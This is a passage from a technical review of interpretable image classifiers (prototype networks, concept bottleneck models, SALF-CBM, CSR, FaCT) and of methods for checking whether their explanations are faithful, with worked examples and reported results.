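A concept bottleneck shows which concepts the model used, but not where in the image it found them or which known examples look similar. The bird labels even discourage the model from using the right part of the image, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, a crow with its wings out of view was labelled as having black wings too. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising the crow from its head.

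### Part prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, compares patches of a new image with stored part prototypes. It needs only class labels for training. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch, and each class has its own prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. For every prototype, ProtoPNet finds the most similar patch. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, give the similarity as

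s = log((d + 1) / (d + η)),

where d is the distance between the two vectors and η is a tiny constant. If η is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 10 scores 0.1.

The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so a patch that resembles a flicker prototype raises the flicker score and lowers the score of each other species by half as much.

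Users cannot view a prototype directly because it is a vector. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how a program searches the training images for the patch closest to each prototype and displays that patch. In the new image, the program draws a box around the area where similarity to the prototype is in the top 10%.

The user sees a box on the new bird, a patch from a training photograph and a similarity score. The box shows where the match is and the patch shows which example it matches, so ProtoPNet is already a hybrid under the stricter definition. The explanation doesn't show what the two patches have in common, which may be colour, shape or texture. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes.

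### One prediction in a toy model

A toy model can combine the two designs. Suppose it has two concepts, "red spot" and "dots". Two prototypes illustrate the red spot, one from a bird's head and one from a bird's tail, and a third prototype shows dots on a breast. For a new photograph, the model calculates these similarities:

| Patch | Red spot, head | Red spot, tail | Dots, breast |
|---|---|---|---|
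| Head | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Breast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Berries | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Branch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each concept's score is the highest similarity that any of its prototypes reaches, which gives 0.9 for "red spot" and 0.8 for "dots". The model then calculates two class scores:

flicker = 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.4 + 3.2 = 8.6

cardinal = 9 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 8.1 − 1.6 = 6.5

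The model predicts "flicker". In its explanation, a red spot on the head, similar to the one in a stored photograph, contributed 5.4, and dots on the breast contributed 3.2.

A user can also intervene. If she rejects "dots", the score for that concept becomes 0, the flicker score falls to 5.4, the cardinal score rises to 8.1, and the prediction changes. If she tells the model to ignore the head, the score for "red spot" only falls to 0.7, because the berries resemble the red spot on the tail. The model still predicts "flicker", with a score of 7.4, but it now relies partly on the berries.

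### Concept maps that users can edit

*Show and Tell*, by Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), adds a map for each concept to a concept bottleneck model. The method, SALF-CBM ("spatially-aware and label-free concept bottleneck model"), starts from a trained network and a set of images with class labels. A language model generates the concepts by listing each class's important features, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. This produced 370 concepts for the bird dataset and 4,741 for ImageNet.

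CLIP scores each concept at 49 places in every training image, each marked with a red circle as in Akash and colleagues' method. A new layer uses these scores as targets and learns to turn the network's activations into one 7-by-7 map per concept.

The model then pools each map into a single number and multiplies it by a class weight:

contribution = (class weight) × (pooled concept score).

The contributions and a constant add up to the class score. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so each class depends on a fairly small set of concepts. The user sees the concepts with the largest contributions, each with an enlarged map of where it appears in the image. SALF-CBM has no stored examples.

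The table compares its accuracy with that of the original network and of LF-CBM, an earlier concept bottleneck model that doesn't produce maps. Places365 is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Model | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| Original network, sparse last layer | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| LF-CBM, sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
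| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| SALF-CBM, not sparse | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

Benou and Riklin Raviv emphasise that SALF-CBM can be more accurate than the original network, but the version that beats it on Places365 and ImageNet doesn't limit the number of concepts per class, so a full explanation could involve thousands of them. The sparse version, which is the one people could reasonably inspect, has a small loss in accuracy of between 0.8 and 2.4 percentage points.

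Users can edit a concept map by raising or lowering its values in one region. In one example, the model classified a photograph of traffic lights as a parking meter. The strongest concepts in the region of the lights were mostly related to signs. Benou and Riklin Raviv increased "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" there by 1, and the prediction changed to "traffic light". The edit helped locate the mistake, but the people who made it already knew the correct answer. It is also unclear how a still photograph could show the ability to change color.

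The maps show where a concept appears, but pooling discards these positions before the model scores the classes. Shuffling the 49 cells of the map for "red spot" would therefore leave the class score unchanged. The model can't learn that a red spot counts on a head but not in a bush, unless the concept itself includes the head. Editing by region is a convenient way to change a concept's total, but it doesn't give the model any spatial reasoning.

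The maps also depend on CLIP. A red circle draws CLIP's attention to one place but leaves the rest of the photograph visible, so the score for that place may partly reflect its surroundings. To test the maps, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version of SALF-CBM whose concepts were whole classes, such as "an image of a goose", and compared its maps with outlines of objects. It labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six saliency methods, although that method did better on another of the three measures. Because the test used whole classes, it is good evidence that the maps can locate whole objects but weaker evidence that they can locate concepts such as "a flashing light".

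### Prototypes that belong to a concept

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Ta, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduces CSR, a model whose prototypes each represent a named concept, unlike ProtoPNet's. CSR works like the toy model, except that it passes the similarity of every prototype directly to the final layer. It compares each prototype with every position in the image, although Nguyen and colleagues' survey incorrectly describes it as comparing lists of concept scores for whole images.

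CSR needs training images labelled with diseases and visible findings, such as fluid in the lungs. The findings serve as the concepts. CSR first trains a network to predict them. For each finding in an image, this network produces a map, which CSR uses as weights to average the activations into one vector.

These vectors worked poorly on other images. For example, a vector for "pacemaker" from one X-ray failed to highlight the pacemaker in another. CSR therefore trains a further layer that moves vectors for the same concept towards shared prototypes and away from the prototypes of other concepts. The experiments used 100 prototypes per concept. CSR replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training image, so that the prototype can be shown as an image.

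For a new X-ray, the user sees the best-matching prototype for each concept, a heatmap of where it matched, the training image it came from and the similarity score. This answers all three questions. However, the example is slightly less specific than it looks, because the prototype vector is a weighted average over the training image and not necessarily a single patch.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

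| Dataset | CSR | Concept bottleneck | Best prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBX11K (chest X-rays) | 94.4 | 88.6 | 94.1 |
| VinDr-CXR (chest X-rays) | 54.6 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| ISIC (skin images) | 71.5 | 45.5 | 69.9 |

CSR did best on all three datasets, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the design loses.

On TBX11K, Ta and colleagues also checked whether the brightest point of the most important heatmap fell inside the area the dataset marks as tuberculosis. It did in 60.9% of cases for CSR, 55.1% for the concept bottleneck and 8.8% for ProtoPNet. A heatmap outside the marked area could still correctly show what the model used, as with the road that helped a model recognise a car.

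They then asked a doctor to review the 1,400 prototypes and discard unsuitable ones. Removing just 14 raised the figure from 60.9% to 79.5%, while the F1 score fell from 94.4 to 94.0. Ta and colleagues take the lower F1 score as a hint that shortcuts had helped the original model. An advantage of a built-in explanation is that a discarded prototype can no longer affect any prediction. But their claim that discarding prototypes nullifies the problem goes too far, since the remaining ones come from the same network and may encode some of the same shortcuts.

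Users can also correct individual predictions. Rejecting a concept sets all its similarities to zero. Drawing a box around an important area multiplies the similarities everywhere else by 0.2, and drawing one around an irrelevant area sets the similarities inside it to zero. Ta and colleagues had a medical student do this for X-rays with uncertain predictions. The F1 score rose from 94.4 to 94.7 with boxes, to 95.1 with rejected concepts and to 94.9 with both. These gains are small and come from one student, and the ranking of the three methods could easily be due to chance.

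### Exact sums and opaque scores

Nguyen and colleagues write that building the explanation into a prototype network ensures that the explanation reflects how the model computes its prediction, which researchers often call being faithful by construction. The claim is true of the last step in the toy model, where the flicker score is 5.4 + 3.2 and no other calculation contributes to it. Post-hoc methods can rarely give such an exact account of a score.

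However, the 0.9 for the head comes from a convolutional network with many layers, and the sum doesn't explain how the network computed it. Each vector in the final grid depends on pixels well beyond its own patch. If painting over the branch reduced the similarity for the head from 0.9 to 0.5, much of the evidence that the explanation attributes to the head would depend on the branch, even though the sum 5.4 + 3.2 = 8.6 is correct.

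Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and its successors for this problem. For each photograph in a bird dataset, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew the usual box. They then made small changes to the pixels outside the box, chosen to reduce the similarity as much as possible. The similarity would not change if it depended only on what was inside the box, but in one example it fell by 75%. The changes can also move the box to another part of the image.

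Because the program searches for the most harmful changes, the test shows that pixels outside the box can affect the similarity, but not how much they contributed to it in the original photograph. That is still enough to refute the natural interpretation that the evidence lies inside the box. Sacha and colleagues propose running each training image through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside the matching area hidden, and penalising differences between the two similarity maps.

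Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness. They add concept scores to an encoder, the part of the network that processes the pixels, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes such encoders as often opaque. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. SALF-CBM and CSR give each concept a map, but like ProtoPNet, they take it from late activations and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, so their maps may be misleading in the same way as its boxes.

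The claim "faithful by construction" therefore holds only for the step from the concept or prototype scores to the class. The step from the pixels to those scores needs a separate argument, which two newer designs are meant to provide.

### Defining a concept by its instances

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that defines each concept with pictures. A segmentation model first cuts the input image into parts, such as the hair, nose and lips of a face. The rest of the model processes each part separately, with everything else masked out.

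For each part, an encoder produces a vector z and compares it with the vector eⱼ of every prototype. The comparison gives each prototype a share of the selection:

qⱼ = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ)).

Each prototype has a list of concept probabilities. The model averages these lists using the shares as weights and rounds each average to yes or no. It then predicts the label from the yes-or-no values for all the parts. Without rounding, the exact score, such as 0.83 instead of 0.79, could pass on extra information about the label.

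The prototypes and their concepts form a readable table. One row might show a picture of blond hair beside "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". If only two rows include "red", then according to Colamonaco and colleagues the model's definition of "red" is "looks like the first picture or looks like the second". For an individual prediction, the user sees each part, the prototype it matched and that prototype's concepts, which together answer all three questions.

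Two measures stop a prototype from containing more than its picture shows. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real part from the training images. It also calculates the prototype's vector by running only that picture through the encoder.

The loss in accuracy was small. The table shows the percentage of labels that each model predicted correctly. The task in ColorMNIST+ is to add two coloured handwritten digits, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

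| Model | ColorMNIST+ | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.2 | 84.7 | 64.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.6 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
| Prototype-grounded model | 99.7 | 83.0 | 63.4 |

On CelebA, the model also predicted the concepts less accurately than the concept bottleneck did (78.5% against 81.3%).

To test the table's usefulness, Colamonaco and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 3s in the ColorMNIST+ training data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then showed a 3 beside the concept "digit is 1". Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. This is a good demonstration that people can repair the model, but a 3 labelled as a 1 is much easier to spot than a cropped nose wrongly labelled "pointy".

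The definition "looks like the first picture or the second" would be more accurate as "looks more like these pictures than like the others", because the shares qⱼ always add up to 1, even for a part that resembles none of the prototypes. In the toy example, the branch has similarities of only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, but the formula turns them into shares of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The two prototypes for "red spot" together receive 0.68, so the model classifies the branch as having a red spot. An empty prototype can help, and the model selected one for missing objects in a dataset of computer-generated scenes.

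The encoder also determines what "looks like" a prototype. The table shows which pictures define "red", but the encoder might match a new part to them by texture or outline rather than colour. Users can check for this by looking at what a concept's prototypes have in common. For instance, the prototypes for "brown hair" showed different hairstyles, which suggests that the style didn't matter.

Masking provides a stronger guarantee, because the encoder cannot use pixels it never receives. But the segmentation model sees the whole image, so the shape of a mask could in principle convey something about the surroundings. The guarantee had no practical value on the bird photographs, because Colamonaco and colleagues treated each photograph as a single part. Their prototypes also reproduced another network's activations instead of pictures. The 63.4% in the table is therefore the accuracy of a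 model that doesn't show where it found a concept.

More prototypes improve accuracy but make the table longer. The CelebA model had 120 rows and the bird model 350, which is a lot to check by eye.

### Tracing a concept back to the pixels

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, take the opposite approach and let the network see the whole image, but build it from layers whose calculations they can trace back exactly. These B-cos layers leave out the bias, the added constant that absorbs part of the relevance in LRP. The output of a B-cos neuron is

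y = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1),

where x contains the inputs, w contains weights scaled to length one, and cos(w, x) measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

Suppose B = 2, the inputs are 3 and 4, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The inputs and weights point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The first input contributes 1.8 to the output and the second contributes 3.2. For a given image, a stack of such layers also computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image.

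FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts into a trained B-cos network, and the remaining layers receive only what it reconstructs from those concepts. This differs from using an autoencoder to study a finished model, where the reconstruction error is a part of the model that the concepts leave out. In FaCT, the prediction has no other source. The autoencoder has no added constants either, so two sums are exact:

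class score = Σ (concept contributions)

concept activation = Σ (pixel contributions).

In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The method can also trace a concept to another in an earlier layer, such as a wheel to a curve.

FaCT shows the user the concepts that contributed most, with a heatmap for each one and the test images that activate it most strongly. When the model mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball, FaCT showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had supported both classes. The ordinary heatmaps didn't make the reason for the mistake clear. FaCT can compare classes this way because they all share one list of concepts.

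On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the same B-cos network without an autoencoder. This gap doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. FaCT took at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 104 without the autoencoder.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether each concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, they averaged the features that DINOv2, another vision model, computed for the highlighted pixels, then compared these averages between images. They subtracted the score of a random heatmap from the resulting similarity because some other methods find separate concepts for each class, and even random heatmaps score about 0.40 when all the images belong to one class. After this correction, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the B-cos network, and people rated FaCT's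 concepts easier to interpret.

The exact sums don't show what would happen if a concept or a pixel were missing. In the small example above, the second input contributed 3.2. If that input becomes 0, the inputs no longer point in the same direction as the weights, the cosine falls to 0.6, and the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than 3.2. As with LRP, requiring the contributions to add up to the output does not determine how to divide it among the inputs.

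A deletion test therefore adds useful evidence. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts from 400 images in order of their contributions, and the class score fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by two other measures of importance. One of these, the Sobol index, estimates importance by switching many random combinations of concepts on and off. The large number of concepts limited them to 4 rounds of sampling instead of the usual 32, so the Sobol index may have performed worse than it could have.

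In the earlier layers, part of the fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image, and removing them made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs because it has no constant terms. When they repeated the test with these concepts left in, FaCT's ranking still did best. But such a concept can contribute a lot to a prediction without giving any information about the particular photograph.

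FaCT is better than the prototype-grounded model at showing which pixels produced a concept score, because it can trace the calculation through every layer. It does less to establish what the concept is, because nobody defines the concepts beforehand and autoencoders trained with different settings find partly different ones. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may not be understandable to people, and that some of FaCT's concepts remain unclear. It is an open question whether a model without the unclear concepts could perform as well.

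Naming the concepts is also still a separate step. In the basketball example, the researchers used a program to suggest three labels for each concept and picked the best one, which for the limbs concept was "flexible".

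## How the parts of a combined explanation can be wrong together

Nguyen and colleagues recommend hybrids partly because one technique can verify another. Besides the "bird beak" unit, they give the example of ProtoTree, a decision tree that compares the image with part prototypes. LIME separately estimates which regions of the image supported the prediction. If LIME highlights the region that ProtoTree matched with a prototype, they consider the explanation more reliable.

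The gain in reliability from combining two explanation methods depends on how often each is wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same images.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or in more and more layers until all of them are random. For a simple model such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new explanation. If the map for a photo of a flicker looks the same after randomisation, it can't show why the trained network recognised the bird. A related check retrains the network on shuffled labels.

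*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the saliency methods tested fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network was trained on correct or random labels. The best-known failures are guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two gradient methods that pass only positive signals back to the pixels.

Later work made these results harder to interpret. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that maps score better on the check the more they change, so a map of random noise would score very well.

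They also show why a faithful map may change very little when the upper layers of a network get random weights and the lower layers keep theirs. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. In residual networks, shortcut connections also carry activations around a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after remain clearly correlated. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation check, but clearly better when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. This matters for hybrids because CRP, PCX and ConEx all use LRP.

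The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted that object and produced a visibly different map for a random network.

Whether two saliency maps count as similar can depend on the measure used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared maps from SplitLRP, a version of LRP, before and after the change. The order of the pixels by importance hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, but a measure of visual similarity fell to roughly 0.5. The two maps would be nearly identical for insertion and deletion tests, which use only this order.

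*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that they are not even necessary when only the upper layers are randomised. A map that stays the same after every layer is randomised is a much clearer failure.

### Concepts and the pictures that define them

A concept explanation depends on both the model and the probe dataset, which is the collection of pictures that defines the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied three explanation methods, each with two probe datasets (ADE20k and Pascal), to a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene.

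One method approximates the network's predictions with a weighted sum of concepts. For hockey arenas, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the method used the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road when it used Pascal. Another method labels individual channels, and 60 of the 123 channels received very different labels from the two datasets. Channel 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

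For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues built one CAV from each dataset for each of 32 concepts. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92 and 88, where guessing would score 50. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A class score can rise along one and fall along the other, so the same network could appear to use chairs as evidence for or against a conference room, depending on the dataset used to build the CAV.

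Collecting more pictures solves only part of the problem. A CAV also varies with the random images used for comparison. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that this variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. However, more pictures from Pascal won't make it resemble ADE20k, since dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but few datasets have concept labels.

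They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to detect each concept, and scored them with a measure of precision that corrects for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation ranged from 9.6% (screen door) to 39.9% (toilet). The network is therefore unlikely to recognise bathrooms by detecting screen doors, even though the explanation includes them.

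Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems slightly too strict, because a network can combine many unreliable clues into a reliable answer. But an explanation that lists "screen door" as if the network had clearly detected one is misleading, and users would notice this only if they could see how well the network detects each concept.

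### Concepts predicted from the wrong place

A concept bottleneck can also predict a concept accurately from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported saliency maps that attributed concepts to the whole image. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with LRP on four bottleneck models for birds. The models predicted concepts with about 95% to 97% accuracy, but the heatmaps generally covered the entire bird, whatever the concept. In one photograph, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were nearly the same. On average, a map's brightest point was about 100 pixels from the relevant body part, in images 299 pixels wide.

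This is essentially the check that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, with LRP in place of Grad-CAM, and the model failed it. But this result alone could mean that the heatmaps were wrong. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided heatmaps by covering parts of the image and measuring how much each concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

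| Images | Model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday objects | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Simple shapes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For birds, the choice of which part to cover made almost no difference. With the tail hidden, the model still predicted the tail's colour, presumably from the head and body. Raman and colleagues prove that a model can predict a concept with little error without using the concept's own region if the concept is closely correlated with enough other concepts.

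The simple shapes were independent of one another, so the model had no such correlations to use, and the ordinary bottleneck relied mainly on the right shape. Even then, pixel changes elsewhere in the image could completely reverse the concept predictions of a seven-layer model when a program searched for the most harmful ones. Like Sacha and colleagues' test of ProtoPNet, this result shows that distant pixels can affect a score, but not that they normally do.

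Raman and colleagues see some promise in newer designs such as the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number and was less affected by harmful pixel changes. But its scores for simple shapes changed almost as much when the researchers covered an unrelated shape as when they covered the right one, a clearly worse result than the ordinary bottleneck's. Another possible remedy is to combine concepts with examples. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) gives every concept a prototype that helps the model find the right region, and reports better localisation with comparable accuracy.

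### What the top examples leave out

Reference images usually come from the top of a ranking, such as the 15 images that activate a channel most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much these images matter by switching off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recording the effect on the network's predictions for the ImageNet validation images. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of a channel's total effect. This is about nine times the share of 15 average images, but it leaves out more than 99% of the channel's effect. The top tenth of the images accounted for only 31%.

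Images that activate a channel less strongly can look quite different from its reference images. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its heatmap could highlight a dog while its reference images showed skiers. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that names channels automatically, has a similar limitation. Its names matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%. Names for colours fit these images better than names for more complex things did.

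Top examples can also hide a shortcut. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest "square" scores were all large squares and showed no sign of this shortcut. But three of six random images with scores near zero were other shapes on the left. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because a large, clear square gets a high score wherever it appears, so position matters more in borderline cases.

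CRP's relevance maximisation changes the ranking of examples but still shows only the top-ranked ones. Adding a few from the middle of the ranking would be better, although they are harder to interpret.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose an explanation consists of a heatmap, a concept name and a set of reference images, and that each part is right 85% of the time. All three parts are right in about 61% of cases (0.85³) if their errors are independent, and in 85% of cases if the errors always coincide.

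| | All parts right | Some right, some wrong | All parts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 61.4% | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| Errors that always coincide | 85% | 0% | 15% |

The second row looks better, but the user has no warning when an explanation is wrong. Suppose a user trusts only explanations whose parts are either all right or all wrong, since only these could look consistent. About one in 180 of those explanations is wrong if errors are independent, compared with about one in seven if errors coincide.

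We can use likelihood ratios to calculate how much agreement between checks supports an explanation. A check's likelihood ratio is the probability that it passes when the explanation is right, divided by the probability that it passes when the explanation is wrong. If a check passes 80% of the units that detect beaks and 20% of those that don't, its likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass raises even odds to 4 to 1. A pass from a second check of the same quality raises the odds to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, provided that the two checks make independent errors.

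If both checks use the same activations and always give the same result, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that, among units that pass the first check, 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones also pass the second. The second check's likelihood ratio is then only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 6 to 1.

Running Grad-CAM on a "beak" unit is closer to the dependent case, because the heatmap is a weighted sum of the activations that produced the unit's score. If the unit actually responds to heads, the score will be high for birds with visible beaks, the heatmap will highlight the head, and both will seem to confirm "beak". In ConEx, Elisha and colleagues multiply presence and relevance from the same layer, and a strong activation tends to raise both. If the "car" vector responds to roads and the network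 also relies on roads, the final map will give the road a high value for "car".

CRP and ConEx link the parts of an explanation through a shared computation, but the more of it the parts share, the less their agreement is evidence that they are correct. Parts that come from separate methods can be used to check each other, though they may describe different events in the model.

Shared data cause the same problem. If the CAV and the reference images both come from Pascal, they will both reflect how often dogs appear there. The masking shared by ConEx and the deletion test is another example. Oikarinen and Weng argue that one model should describe a channel and a different model should check the description, because a shared error would inflate the score. They use two versions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. This is better than using one version twice, but the two versions may still share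 some errors.

Nguyen and colleagues' claim is therefore true in a limited sense. A check by another method can raise confidence, but how much depends on how independent the two methods are. The most useful checks change something and measure the effect, such as covering the beak to see whether the "beak" score falls. These checks have their own errors, but they don't just reread the same activations.

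### When the parts disagree

*XALIGN* (2026) cites interviews in which data scientists said that explanation methods often disagree and that they had no streamlined way to find out why. It suggests using these disagreements to learn more about the model.

Two maps can differ and both be right if one explains "why husky?" and the other explains "why husky and not shih-tzu?", a distinction that Elisha and colleagues draw. A user should therefore check that the parts explain the same class against the same alternative before looking for an error.

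If the parts of a combined explanation disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which part. Suppose a concept bottleneck predicts "black wings" and the heatmap highlights the head. The heatmap may be wrong, or the model may infer the wing colour from the head, in which case the heatmap is right and the concept's name is misleading. The results of Raman and colleagues make the second explanation plausible for birds. The user can test it by covering the wings and then the head, and checking which change affects the "black wings" score.

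The imaginary check above fails 20% of the good units and 80% of the bad ones, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. One pass and one failure from independent checks cancel out, so the user is back at even odds and has no good reason to trust the more attractive of the two parts.

Some hybrids hide disagreement between their parts. ConEx multiplies a map of concept presence by a map of relevance, so its final map is dark wherever either is missing. But relevance without a concept could mean that the network is using something the concept list lacks. The combined map is easier to read, but showing the separate maps as well would preserve this information.

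### Tests for the whole explanation

Researchers can test an explanation by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if no shortcut changed more than 10%.

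The table shows how closely four kinds of saliency map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match. All the images contained the tag, but only some of the networks relied on it.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
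| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps found the tag, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient map was even slightly closer to the ideal for the normal network. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also raised the most false alarms for dogs and hands, which fits its record on randomisation checks.

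TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but only if somebody tested the matching concept. It missed the blur even when somebody tested for it. When somebody tested only other concepts, TCAV's scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. Influence functions returned more training images with the shortcut, but only if the user started from an image that contained it.

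Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who didn't know about possible shortcuts gave the unreliable network a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw no explanation. Among participants who knew what to look for, only those shown TCAV clearly rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

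The experiment tested the three kinds of explanation separately. All three depend on somebody choosing the right image or concept, so their errors are far from independent, and showing them together would probably not have solved the main problem. For example, three explanations of an untagged X-ray could agree perfectly without revealing that the model relies on the tag.

Some hybrids have also been tested on planted shortcuts. In De Santis and colleagues' test, Visual-TCAV mostly tracked the influence of the lettered tags, but users again had to name the tag first. PCX doesn't require users to name the shortcut. In Pahde and colleagues' 2025 tests, however, it isolated the planted noise but not the pacemakers, so success with an artificial shortcut doesn't guarantee success with a natural one.

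Randomisation checks should cover every part of an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists these checks mainly for saliency maps and puts other kinds of explanation in brackets. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies one to CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from a network. CRAFT passed, because its concepts for "chain saw" changed drastically when the network's weights were random. The new concepts mostly reflected colours. Since a random network can group pictures by colour, a row of reference images that all show red objects doesn't show that training produced a "red spot" channel.

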